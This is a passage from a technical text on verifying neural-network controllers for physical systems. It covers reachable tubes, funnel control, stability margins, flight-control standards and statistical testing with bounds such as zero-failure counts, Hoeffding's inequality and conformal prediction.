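At 2.5 seconds, the grid method rules out 9% of the state space and NNV rules out 29%. But the grid method is practical only for plants with few states, because each extra state multiplies the number of grid points. In a longer study of the rover, with horizons of up to 5 seconds, bounding the network's commands on 100 million grid points took about half an hour. The grid solution is also a numerical approximation, so a strict proof would need a bound on its error.

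Lin and colleagues also verified an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A simple formula steers it using position and heading estimates that a neural network derives from camera images. The aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds under any errors within a bound that covers 99.68% of those observed in the test images. If the camera took ten independent images per second, almost half of all 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the bound, although one such error need not cause a failure.

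Newer tools can handle more states. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a tool called CLIPPER and tests it on 12 standard tasks in which a neural controller must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. CLIPPER solves two that the established tool CORA does not, one involving an aircraft with 12 states and the other an attitude controller with six.

A tube can also widen because the real uncertainty grows. If the network in the example plant applied the planned commands without any correction, the deviation would follow d⁺ = 1.2d + e + w. Starting exactly on the plan, the half-widths would be:

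| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With correction | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Without correction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 1.34 | 1.86 | 2.48 |

With a safety limit of 2, no uncorrected plan could be longer than five steps. The same problem arises with the learned plant model in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026). Its experiments use a simplified tube and a horizon chosen to account for tube growth, and it recommends adding feedback corrections for longer horizons.

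### Funnels

The constructions so far need a model of the plant, but *funnel control* needs very little information about it. The engineer chooses a boundary for the tracking error, usually one that narrows with time, and the controller adjusts its gain to keep the error inside. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) explains that the gain is almost zero when the error is near zero and grows rapidly near the boundary. *Prescribed-performance control* is a separate method that also keeps the error within a chosen boundary.

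Bold, Lanza and Worthmann (2025), in *Two-component controller design to safeguard data-driven predictive control*, use a funnel to supervise a learned controller. They combine the tracking error and its rate of change into a scaled error E, which would reach 1 at the edge of the funnel. The funnel's command is

−E/(1 − E²),

which is 0.67 in size at E = 0.5, 4.7 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. The supervisor adds this command to the learned one only if E has exceeded a threshold during the last τ seconds, and multiplies it by the largest excess in that time. The time τ prevents chattering.

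They prove that the tracking error stays within the boundary for any bounded command from the learned controller. This is similar to the containment guarantee of the Simplex architecture, but it holds for a moving reference and needs no detailed model. The theorem assumes that the direction in which the command acts is known and that the supervisor measures the error and its rate of change continuously. It does not bound the size of the funnel's command. Bold and colleagues warn that a threshold close to 1 makes the supervisor react late and causes high peaks in the command.

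A real actuator may not be able to deliver such peaks. *Robust Hybrid-Gain Control with Prescribed Transient Performance* (2026) calculates the least effort required for the plant dx/dt = u + w. If the boundary narrows exponentially from ρ₀ to ρ₁ at rate r, and the disturbance can reach W, no controller can guarantee the funnel from every permitted start unless its command can reach

W + r(ρ₀ − ρ₁).

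If the boundary narrows from 0.9 to 0.3 with a time constant of 1.5 seconds and the disturbance is at most 0.05, the command must be able to reach 0.45. With a time constant of 0.5 seconds, it must be able to reach 1.25, which is more than an actuator limited to 1 can deliver.

Hastir and Reis (2026), in *Prescribed-Performance Position Tracking for Infinite-Dimensional Passive Systems*, add a supervisor that adjusts the funnel controller itself. It monitors a scaled error and raises a damping gain by a fixed amount whenever this error reaches a set level. They prove that the supervisor raises the gain only finitely many times if the plant loses energy through damping in a suitable way. In a simulation of a flexible beam, the boundary for its tip position narrowed from 0.9 to 0.3, and one increase was enough. The theorem does not give the number of increases in advance, and the study does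 not include a neural network.

### Using a tube to trigger the supervisor

If all the assumptions hold, the state of the example plant never leaves its tube. A deviation above 0.5 therefore proves that something is wrong with the network, the model, the sensors or the assumed disturbance. But a supervisor that waits for such a deviation may act too late. Suppose the plan is at 1.5 and the state is at the edge of the tube, at 2. If the network fails and sends 1, the next state can be 3.45, which is beyond the limit of 2.

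A safer supervisor checks each command before sending it. The next deviation will be 1.2d + u − v + w, so the supervisor can accept the network's command if

|1.2d + u − v| ≤ 0.45.

Otherwise the supervisor sends v − 0.7d, which reduces the deviation to at most 0.3. The state therefore stays in the tube whatever the network does. When the state is on the plan, the network's command may differ from the planned one by up to 0.45. At the upper edge of the tube, the network has to send a command at least 0.15 lower than planned.

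The rover in the study by Lin and colleagues also acts in advance. In the dark, the uncertainty about its position grows by 0.1 metres per second, and switching on its headlights removes that uncertainty. For each state, Lin and colleagues compute how long the rover can drive without lights before it could reach a state from which a collision is possible even with perfect sensing. The rover switches them on before that time is up, slightly earlier under the neural controller than under the predictive controller that the neural one imitates.

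A gust stronger than assumed can still push the state out of the tube, after which the tube guarantees nothing. The supervisor must then rely on the recoverable set, which depends on the machine's real limits and not on the plan. The baseline should keep control until a new plan exists whose tube contains the current state. If the state is at 2.2, for example, a new plan would have to start at 1.7 or above, but plans must stay within 1.5, so no permitted plan exists until the baseline has brought the state back to 2.

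The supervisor must not simply move the centre of the tube to the current state, because otherwise a faulty network could drift by 0.5, get a new tube, drift by another 0.5, and so travel any distance without triggering an intervention.

### When a tube suits the task

A tube is useful for tracking because engineers can compare it directly with obstacles and limits. If its half-width is 0.5, a planner only has to keep the plan at least 0.5 from every obstacle. Like an ultimate bound, a tube based on an error bound can remain valid after retraining, but a reachable tube computed for a specific network has to be recomputed.

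A wide tube can make a task impossible. *PA-SaR* (2026) compares three planners for simulated search-and-rescue robots, one with a fixed tube, one with an adaptive tube and one with no tube, in 500 matched runs each. The planner with the fixed tube kept the largest safety margins but completed substantially fewer missions than the others. In one scenario, its tube ruled out a passage that the ordinary limits allowed. The planner with the adaptive tube kept margins between those of the other two.

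The guarantee also depends on the assumed errors. If the total error in the example plant is 0.3 per step instead of 0.25, the tube's half-width is 0.6, and a plan at 1.5 no longer guarantees that the state stays within 2. Engineers can estimate a tube from test runs instead of assuming an error bound, but the claim is then statistical.

The state can move freely inside the tube, just as it can inside the ball of an ultimate bound, and it need not converge to the plan. But contraction does make it converge when there is no disturbance.

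## What do gain, phase and delay margins show about a neural controller?

A tube or an ultimate bound holds only while the errors in the loop stay below an assumed size. A *stability margin* is the amount by which the loop can change before it becomes unstable. Aircraft engineers have specified margins for decades, so they can use measured margins to compare a neural controller with the conventional controller it would replace.

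### Gain, phase and delay

The *gain margin* is the range of factors g that can multiply the command without making the loop unstable. A worn actuator that delivers 80% of every command corresponds to g = 0.8. Under the baseline, the example plant follows

x⁺ = (1.2 − 0.7g)x,

which converges if g is between 0.286 and 3.14. Engineers usually express such factors in decibels (dB), as 20 log₁₀ g, so doubling the gain adds about 6 dB. The baseline's range is −10.9 to +9.9 dB.

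The *delay margin* is the longest extra delay that leaves the loop stable. The baseline's delay margin is one step. With one added step of delay, the example plant follows x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7x(k−1), and its swings shrink by 16% per step. With two added steps, they grow by 6% per step.

The *phase margin* concerns a sine wave that travels around the loop. At each frequency ω, the *loop transfer function* L is a complex number that describes how one trip changes the wave's size and timing. For the baseline, L = 0.7/(e^(iω) − 1.2). An oscillation can sustain itself if

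1 + fL = 0,

where f is the change to the loop. A change of gain is f = g, a phase lag of φ is f = e^(−iφ), and a delay of τ steps is f = e^(−iωτ). The phase margin is the smallest lag φ that satisfies the equation. For the baseline it is 56.4 degrees, at a frequency where the wave advances 35.7 degrees per step. One step of delay uses up 35.7 degrees of the margin, and two steps would need 71.3. Dividing 56.4 by 35.7 gives a delay margin of 1.58 steps.

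### When gain and phase change together

On a real machine, gain and delay usually change together. The baseline still converges if its gain doubles or if one step of delay is added, but not with both changes, because the delay lowers the upper gain limit from 3.14 to 1.43. The plant then follows x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 1.4x(k−1), and its swings grow by 18% per step.

The *disk margin* allows for simultaneous changes. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, define a family of changes whose symmetric version is

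f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), with |δ| < α,

where δ is a complex number. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable under every f in the family. It equals the smallest value of 2|1 + L|/|1 − L| over all frequencies. A disk margin of α guarantees stability for gain factors between (2 − α)/(2 + α) and its inverse, and for phase changes of up to 2 arctan(α/2). For the baseline, α is 1.03, which guarantees factors from 0.32 to 3.14 and 54.7 degrees. These are close to the separate margins, so the baseline has no hidden weakness of this kind.

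A loop can tolerate a large change in gain or phase alone, yet become unstable when both change by smaller amounts. Seiler and colleagues describe a third-order loop that stays stable if the gain rises by a factor of 3.6 or the phase lags by 29.1 degrees, but becomes unstable if the gain rises by 23% and the phase lags by 23 degrees together. They also construct a loop that tolerates 45 degrees of phase and gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1, yet becomes unstable after a small combined change. They warn that automated design over a rich class of controllers can produce such loops, because the optimisation may improve the separate margins while making the combined one worse. Neural networks are one such class, so the warning applies to neural controllers.

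### What flight-control standards require

A 1975 US military specification required gain and phase margins that vary with airspeed and frequency. The US Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) replaced it and refers new designs to SAE's *Aerospace* standard AS94900, which also has a table of required margins.

The US aviation regulator's guidance for civil transport aircraft, *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (FAA, 2024), gives margins for structural vibrations that interact with the control system, though an applicant may justify other criteria. NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations* (2022) describes current practice for rockets, where margins are lower once engineers have varied the model's parameters.

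| Document | Motion | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 military specification | Aircraft motion below the first structural vibration, at operational speeds | 6 dB | 45° |
| 1975 military specification | Structural vibrations, at operational speeds | 8 dB | 60° |
| FAA | Structural vibrations, up to the design dive speed | 6 dB | 60° |
| NASA | Rocket as a rigid body, nominal model | 6 dB | 30° |
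| NASA | Rocket as a rigid body, varied parameters | 3 dB | 20° |

The example baseline would meet the 45-degree requirement but not the 60-degree one. The military specification and the FAA guidance apply to one feedback loop at a time and treat gain and phase separately, so a loop can meet both and still have a small disk margin.

### Linearising a network

The most direct way to find a network's margins is to replace it with its slope at an operating point and analyse the resulting linear loop. In the chapter on ultimate boundedness, the network u = −0.7x + 0.2 sin(2x) differed from the baseline by at most 0.2. Its slope is −0.3 at the target and about −1.1 at x = 1.5. If the same network also holds the plant at a set point of 1.5, with a constant command added to balance the plant's growth, its margins there are quite different:

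| Controller | Stable gain factors | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.29 to 3.14 | 56° | 1.6 steps |
| Network at 0 | 0.67 to 7.33 | 43° | 3.6 steps |
| Network at 1.5 | 0.18 to 2.01 | 51° | 0.9 steps |

At the target, the network becomes unstable if the actuator loses a third of its effectiveness. That is a 3.5 dB reduction, so the network fails a 6 dB requirement. The ultimate bound of 0.5 does not show this weakness. At 1.5, the network meets a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45 degrees, but one step of delay makes it unstable because it reacts more strongly and the critical frequency is higher. An engineer therefore has to check delay directly as well as phase.

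Accurate training does not ensure good margins. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022) shows that networks trained to high accuracy can often fail to stabilise a system, and proposes architectures that guarantee at least local stability. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) takes several networks that imitate an optimal controller for a simulated quadcopter, linearises each closed loop at hover, and computes its eigenvalues and the delay at which hovering becomes unstable. Networks with one hidden layer tolerated considerably more delay than deeper ones, although deeper and wider networks generally imitate the optimal controller better.

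*Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations* (2019) uses the same kind of analysis and finds a delay margin of 63.8 milliseconds at hover. It then simulates a manoeuvre with delays of 0, 18 and 36 milliseconds. As the delay increased, the quadrotor strayed from the planned trajectory and could not hover at the end, even though the longest delay was little more than half the margin. This is probably because the delay left the quadrotor too far from hover for the linear analysis to apply.

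Engineers can also fit a linear model to recorded motions. *Learning-based Trajectory Tracking for Bird-inspired Flapping-Wing Robots* (2024) does this for a robot with a learned controller and finds that every pole of the fitted model is stable. This is evidence of local stability, but it does not show how much gain or delay the loop could tolerate.

### Injecting gain and delay

Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, measure margins without a model. They start the system near its equilibrium, multiply the controller's commands by a fixed factor or delay its measurements, and check whether the motion is stable. They repeat the test with other factors and delays to find the limits. The method works for any controller, in simulation or on hardware.

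One study uses these measurements during learning to search for controllers that combine good performance with a large margin. It tests them on a Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm. These controllers outperformed those optimised for performance alone, both when transferred from simulation to the real pendulum and when learned directly on it.

The test result depends on how long each run lasts and what counts as a failure. If the example baseline's gain rises by a factor of 3.2, just beyond the limit, the undisturbed state changes sign and grows by 4% at every step. Starting from 0.001, it reaches only 0.007 after 50 steps, so a short test could miss the instability. In a longer run, the actuator limit stops the growth, and the state keeps oscillating between about -0.45 and 0.45. A test that counts only divergence as a failure would pass this loop. The engineer should therefore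 limit the oscillation the test allows, based on the motion that normal disturbances cause. Each test also covers one gain or delay from a few starting states, so passing it provides only statistical evidence.

### Training for a guaranteed margin

A controller can earn a high reward in training and still have small margins. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a classic example in which the optimal controller for a system with incomplete, noisy measurements has very small margins. If reinforcement learning finds this optimum, the resulting controller may fail on a machine that differs slightly from the simulation.

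Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, guarantee a disk margin by correcting the network during training. The plant is linear apart from the allowed uncertainty, and the network may have internal memory. It has no constant terms, so it cannot shift the equilibrium. The proof uses two facts:

- For common activation functions such as ReLU, the output w lies between zero and the input v, so w(v − w) ≥ 0.
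- The uncertain part of the loop can return at most α times the signal it receives, measured by total energy.

They look for a quadratic Lyapunov function of the plant's state and the network's memory that proves stability for every signal consistent with both facts. The conditions form a matrix inequality, which a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, can solve. Training alternates between learning and correction:

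1. A reinforcement-learning step changes the weights to increase the reward.
2. A semidefinite program looks for a Lyapunov function that proves the required margin for the new weights.
3. If it finds none, further programs replace the weights with nearby ones for which a proof exists.

Junnarkar and colleagues first transform the variables to make the search for nearby weights convex.

They tested the method in simulation on a cart that carries a flexible rod. The required disk margin was α = 0.353, which guarantees about 3 dB and 20 degrees. The reward favoured small deviations and small commands, with a maximum of 4,000. Over three training runs per controller, the average results were:

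| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained networks | None | About 3,000 each |
| Network with the new method | 0.353 | About 2,250 |
| Linear controller trained the same way | 0.353 | About 1,500 |

The constrained network recovers half of the reward that the linear controller loses. But another design method might have produced a better linear controller than this training procedure did, so the experiment does not establish how much a network improves on the best linear controller with the same margin. Junnarkar and colleagues also do not report the unconstrained networks' margins, which may have been adequate.

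The required margin is modest. It corresponds to NASA's figures for a rocket with varied parameters, while guaranteeing 6 dB and 45 degrees through a symmetric disk would need α = 0.83. The proof assumes a rigid rod and no limit on the command, whereas the simulation uses a flexible rod and clips the command at 20 newtons. The guarantee covers the flexible rod only if its bending stays within the permitted uncertainty and the command is not clipped.

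Under these assumptions, the result is stronger than a margin from linearisation. The condition on the activation functions holds for inputs of any size, so the proof covers every state. The proof also allows the uncertainty to vary with time. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) later applied matrix inequalities to the supervisor, using them to choose a linear controller that keeps a prescribed gain margin while a safety filter is active.

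### What a single margin can miss

Margins are useful for neural controllers because they show sensitivity to delay, which a proof for an ideal model can leave out, and because regulators already accept them as evidence. Junnarkar and colleagues argue that the lack of such guarantees has limited the use of networks in aerospace. But a margin measured at one operating point applies only near that point, and it does not establish a region of attraction or limit how far the state can move.

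Even a conventional controller's margins can vary widely during one flight. *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* (2026) evaluates two non-neural controllers for a rocket's landing. The simpler one meets its 6 dB requirement over most of the flight but falls below it in two regions. With uncertain parameters, its worst-case margin is close to 2 dB for most of the flight. NASA recommends using linear models along the whole trajectory, together with nonlinear simulations. A neural controller needs test points at least as close together, because its slope can change between two points where its margins are good.

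A controller with poor margins can still keep the state from travelling far. The network with the error 0.2 sin(20x) has no margin because its equilibrium is already unstable, but its state stays within a known bound.

A controller with several commands can have good margins in each channel and still lose stability when small changes occur in several channels at once. Seiler and colleagues show this with a simplified spinning satellite that has two inputs. When one channel is unchanged, the other tolerates any positive gain and has a phase margin of 90 degrees. But the satellite becomes unstable if one gain falls to 0.9 while the other rises to 1.1. A *multi-loop disk margin*, which lets every channel vary independently, guarantees stability only for gain factors between 0.905 and 1.105. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) reports margins for each loop separately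 and for two loops together. A neural controller with several outputs also needs both analyses.

### Testing with the supervisor on and off

A supervisor can hide a network's poor margins by intervening before the state diverges. Suppose a network in the example plant copies the baseline exactly, and an engineer multiplies its command by 0.25. The loop becomes x⁺ = 1.025x, so with the supervisor off, the engineer sees the state slowly grow. With a supervisor that hands over to the baseline when the state reaches 1, the state never exceeds 1.025. If the test requires only that the state stay within 2, the loop passes even when the factor is zero. The engineer would conclude that the gain has no lower limit, although the network's limit is 0.286.

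If switching the supervisor off is too dangerous on real hardware, the engineer can run the test in simulation, or leave the supervisor on and count every intervention as a failure.

A gain factor applied before the supervisor changes only the network's commands, while one applied after it represents a weak actuator and changes the baseline's commands too. With a factor of 0.25 after the supervisor, the state keeps growing after the handover, because the baseline no longer stabilises the plant either. Only a test with the supervisor on shows that the supervisor cannot handle this fault.

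A safety filter has margins of its own because it changes the loop whenever it acts. Mousavi and colleagues analyse a linear plant with a single straight boundary and multiply only the filter's correction by a factor κ. They prove that:

- The state stays in the safe set for every κ of at least 1.
- For κ below 1, the command violates the filter's safety condition whenever the filter is active.
- The loop converges from every starting state if the linear system with the filter active is stable for that κ.

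A correction that is too strong can therefore destabilise the loop while keeping it safe. Take a cart with position p, velocity v and dv/dt = u, whose network behaves like u = −4p − 2v. Without a filter, this loop is stable for every positive gain factor. A filter with α(h) = h enforces p + v ≤ 1. At p = −4 and v = 0, the network commands 16 and the filter allows at most 5, so the correction is −11. If the correction is 50% too strong, the command becomes −0.5 and the cart accelerates away from the target. It never turns back, although it always satisfies the safety limit. The largest factor by which the correction can be multiplied with convergence still guaranteed is 4/3.

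A test in which the filter never acts would not reveal the cart's limit of 4/3. Phase lag or delay in the correction can also destabilise a loop while the filter is active, and Mousavi and colleagues give exact conditions for both. They add that no equally simple rule determines whether the state stays safe under either, so an engineer has to check safety separately.

When there are several constraints, each combination of active and inactive constraints gives a different loop. *Robust Linear Design for Flight Control Systems with Operational Constraints* (2025) computes gain and phase margins for every combination, so three constraints give eight sets of margins. It computes each set as if the combination never changed. Switching between stable loops can cause divergence, as Branicky's example showed, so the engineer also needs tests in which the added gain or delay makes the supervisor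 repeatedly intervene and release control.

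## How much can a finite number of test runs prove?

Besides measuring margins, an engineer can test the whole loop by running it many times from random initial conditions and counting the failures. If the runs are independent and resemble later use, the count gives a statistical bound on the failure rate without a plant model or a Lyapunov function. But showing that failures are very rare takes a very large number of runs.

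### Runs without a failure

Suppose each run fails with an unknown probability p. Then N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To claim with confidence 1 − δ that p is below ε, the engineer needs enough runs that a loop with p = ε would pass them all with probability at most δ:

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this gives 2,995 runs, so 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Because ln(1/0.05) is about 3, N runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/N at the same confidence. The 95% means that a loop with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass the 3,000-run test at most 5% of the time.

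If a controller runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours therefore requires at least ln(20) × 10⁹, or about three billion, failure-free hours. A thousand machines running day and night would need about 340 years to accumulate that many.

A test can also allow some failures. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (Karg, Alamo and Lucia, 2019) uses the binomial distribution to compute how many runs such a test needs. Allowing one failure raises the requirement from 2,995 runs to about 4,740. The formula also covers several controllers tested on the same random conditions, if δ is divided by the number of controllers.

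They apply it to a simulated kite that tows a boat and must stay at least 100 metres above the water. The kite pulls hardest close to that limit. Four neural controllers imitate predictive controllers with different height margins, and each flew 1,388 runs of 60 seconds:

| Height margin | 0 m | 2 m | 4 m | 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that stayed above 100 m | 660 | 1,380 | 1,385 | 1,387 |
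| Average pull (kN) | 227.5 | 226.0 | 224.2 | 222.2 |

The test allowed three failures, so the controllers with margins of 4 and 6 metres passed. With 99.9999% confidence, each breaks the height limit in at most 2% of such runs. By the same formula, 95% confidence would have needed 626 runs. Raising the confidence takes fewer extra runs than lowering the bound on the failure rate, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/δ but in proportion to 1/ε.

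### Testing an assumption and proving the rest

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) combine sampling with a proof. They design a predictive controller for a simulated chemical reactor with two states and prove that it tolerates command errors of up to 0.0051. They then train a network on 1.6 million solved examples to imitate this controller. A test run succeeds if the network's error stays within the tolerance at every step until the state reaches a small terminal set, where a linear controller can take over.

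*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the observed success rate m can be from the true success probability μ:

P(|m − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)). Hertneck and colleagues used 34,980 runs and δ = 0.01, so ε is 0.0087. Subtracting 0.87 percentage points from the observed success rate of 99.87% leaves 99%. They conclude with 99% confidence that the loop is stable and obeys its limits for at least 99% of starting states drawn uniformly from those the predictive controller can handle. Sampling, training and testing took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

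The finite runs test only the size of the network's error. The claim extends to all later times because it also relies on the proofs for the predictive and terminal controllers. These proofs assume that the model is exact.

Repeated checking weakens the stated confidence. If a test fails, the engineer adds runs and checks again, or retrains the network and starts over, but Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single check with a fixed number of runs. The reported bound is almost exactly the 99% target, so testing probably stopped as soon as the bound reached it. Dividing δ by ten to allow for ten checks would lower the bound to 98.8%. The conclusion still holds, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a very conservative bound when failures are rare. With roughly 45 observed failures, an exact binomial calculation supports a success rate of about 99.8%, even with this correction.

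Later work has improved on this method in several ways:

- **Fewer runs.** With the method of Karg and colleagues, 1,287 runs with at most three failures support the same claim of 99% at 99% confidence.
- **Direct tests of the outcome.** *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) applies Hoeffding's inequality to stability and constraint satisfaction, so a network may differ from its teacher where the difference does no harm.
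- **Error bounds from training.** *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) designs the training for a chosen error bound, which removes the need to check the bound afterwards if the method's assumptions hold.
- **Checks during operation.** In the method of Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, the network proposes a whole plan. A supervisor simulates the plan and uses it only if it obeys the limits and costs no more than a stored safe plan.

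Hose and colleagues prove that, if the model is exact, the last of these methods obeys the limits and converges for any network. In simulation, the network alone was safe in 99.9% of runs on a version of the same reactor and in 84.8% of runs on a quadcopter with ten states. With the supervisor, every run was safe. The supervisor used the stored plan 49% of the time on the reactor, almost always because that plan scored better on the control objective, and 8% of the time on the quadcopter, mostly to avoid breaking a limit.

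### Accurate networks that fail to stabilise

Developers often measure a network's error at separate test states instead of along whole runs. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, found that these measurements can mislead. They trained networks to control an unstable system with 64 state variables, an approximation of a partial differential equation. They measured the error at 66,060 states taken from 400 optimal runs, then simulated each controller from 100 random starts at the edge of the training region.

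More accurate networks were stable more often on average, but some very accurate ones still failed. In one such run, the state followed the optimal path closely until about t = 15 and then became unstable. Two designs stabilised the system in every run, even when their accuracy was low. Both add a learned correction to a linear controller and hold the target exactly. For any one of these controllers, 100 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 3% at 95% confidence.

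Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues prove that the state is ultimately bounded if the largest error in a region is small enough, but a sample can easily miss that error. Let F be the probability that a random state has an error more than ε below the true maximum. Then N independent samples all miss the maximum by more than ε with probability Fᴺ. In a system with many state variables, F can be extremely close to 1. For example, if the region is a 64-dimensional ball, a ball with half its radius fills only about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of its volume, so uniform sampling would almost never hit the smaller ball. Even knowing the true maximum may not be enough to tell whether the system is stable, as the two networks with sine errors showed.

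In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), Benazet, Ricca and colleagues test a network that imitates a predictive controller for a power tool. Its average torque error was below 0.1%, but the error exceeded the 2% tolerance at some point in 2% of 35,000 simulated runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, at least 97.1% of runs stay within the tolerance, with 99% confidence. Unlike Hertneck and colleagues, they don't prove that the predictive controller tolerates such errors, so the 97.1% figure measures how reliably the network imitates the controller, not whether the system is stable.

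Conversely, every run can converge even though the certificate fails, as happened with the twelve-state quadrotor. In *Neural-NPV Control*, Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026) train a controller and a Lyapunov function for a pendulum and a quadrotor whose dynamics vary with time. For each system, all one million simulated runs from the estimated region of attraction converged. But when they searched for violations of the Lyapunov decrease condition, about 1% of the million samples violated it. The runs support a failure rate below three in a million at 95% confidence, but only for the single pattern of variation used in each simulation. The Lyapunov function was meant to cover every permitted pattern.

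### Tubes estimated from data

*Conformal prediction* turns recorded runs into a tube without assuming a particular distribution of errors. The engineer gives each of n calibration runs a score, such as its largest distance from the plan, and sorts the scores. The half-width q of the tube is the score in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

A new run then stays within q of the plan at every step with probability at least 1 − α. Its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places among all the scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1). *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) uses 100 calibration runs to draw 90% bands around the motion of a noisy system with a neural controller. For 100 runs at the 90% level, the rule selects the 91st smallest score.

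The runs have to be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. According to *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025), runs with independently drawn starts and disturbances meet this condition. There also have to be enough runs. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) gives a version of the rule in which the tube becomes infinitely wide if k exceeds n.

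Scoring whole runs takes far less data than setting a separate bound for each step. For 95% coverage over 100 steps, each separate bound would have to hold with probability 99.95%, which takes at least 1,999 calibration runs. With one score per run, 19 runs are enough. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) tightens the tube further by weighting the steps of each run.

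The probability 1 − α is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a tube that is too narrow. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, there is a 2.5% chance that the tube contains fewer than 90% of future runs. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) adds a confidence level. With confidence 1 − δ, its tube contains a new run with probability at least 1 − α, and the number of calibration runs needed does not depend on how long each run is. For example, if the half-width is the largest deviation in 90 runs, the tube contains at least 95% of future runs with 99% confidence. The 99% comes from the zero-failure calculation, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just below 0.01.

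A statistical tube can be much narrower than a worst-case one. In the example plant, the worst-case tube had a half-width of 0.5. If the network's error and the disturbance were independent at each step and spread evenly over their ranges, the deviation would have a standard deviation of 0.14. A constant error could still push the state to the edge of the wider tube, and calibration runs with random errors would not reveal this.

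Conformal bounds can also cover just part of a control loop. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses them to bound the errors of a neural perception system, then applies reachability analysis to a known plant model. This gives a set of states for each time step, and the system stays within these sets at every step with probability at least 1 − α.

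For stability, *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) combines two conformal bounds that fail with probabilities of at most δ₁ and δ₂. Both hold over a finite time with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂, which is 90% if δ₁ and δ₂ are each 5%. This does not establish exponential stability over that time, because violations of the stability condition add a term to the bound.

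### Estimating the worst state in a region

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, use statistics to check a Lyapunov function instead of the runs themselves. They want to show that dV/dt is negative throughout a region, apart from a small inner set that a local analysis has already covered. They estimate the largest value of dV/dt in four steps:

1. From many random states, they climb towards higher values of dV/dt, adding random noise at every step.
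2. They divide the final values into blocks and keep the largest from each block.
3. They fit the distribution that *extreme value theory* predicts for such maxima. It has a location a, a scale b and a negative shape parameter ξ, so it ends at a − b/ξ.
4. They resample the block maxima to get an upper confidence bound on this endpoint, and accept the region if the bound is negative and the distribution fits.

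At the chosen confidence, V decreases throughout the region if the samples come from the distribution that the noisy search would reach after a very long time, the blocks are large, and the maximum is an isolated peak without a flat top. Zanotta and colleagues call the result a conditional certificate because it is in general impossible to tell from a finite search whether it has explored the region well enough.

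On a standard oscillator with two states, the method certified 83% of the true region of attraction at 99% confidence. An exact method using the same Lyapunov function certified 95% of the region. With the paper's own, simpler Lyapunov function, the method certified 37%. It also accepted a linear system with 500 states at a nominal 99.99% within ten minutes, whereas none of the exact methods tested got past 20 states.

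The 500-state result is weaker evidence than it looks. The stability of a linear system follows directly from its eigenvalues, so the test shows only that the method is fast on a problem with an easier solution. In high dimensions, the estimated endpoint also becomes very sensitive to small errors in ξ. By the paper's theorem, ξ is −2/n for an ordinary smooth peak in n dimensions. With two states, ξ is −1 and the endpoint is a + b. With 500 states, ξ is −0.004 and the endpoint is a + 250b, so an estimate of −0.008 would halve its distance from a. The experiments did not include a neural controller.

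### Objections to test evidence

Test runs are short compared with a machine's working life. If each run lasts a minute, 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1% per minute. That still allows a rate of almost 6% per hour if the minutes are independent. A slow instability may not show up at all in such short runs. Longer runs help, and so does a proof that covers what happens after the run ends, like the one Hertneck and colleagues use for the terminal set.

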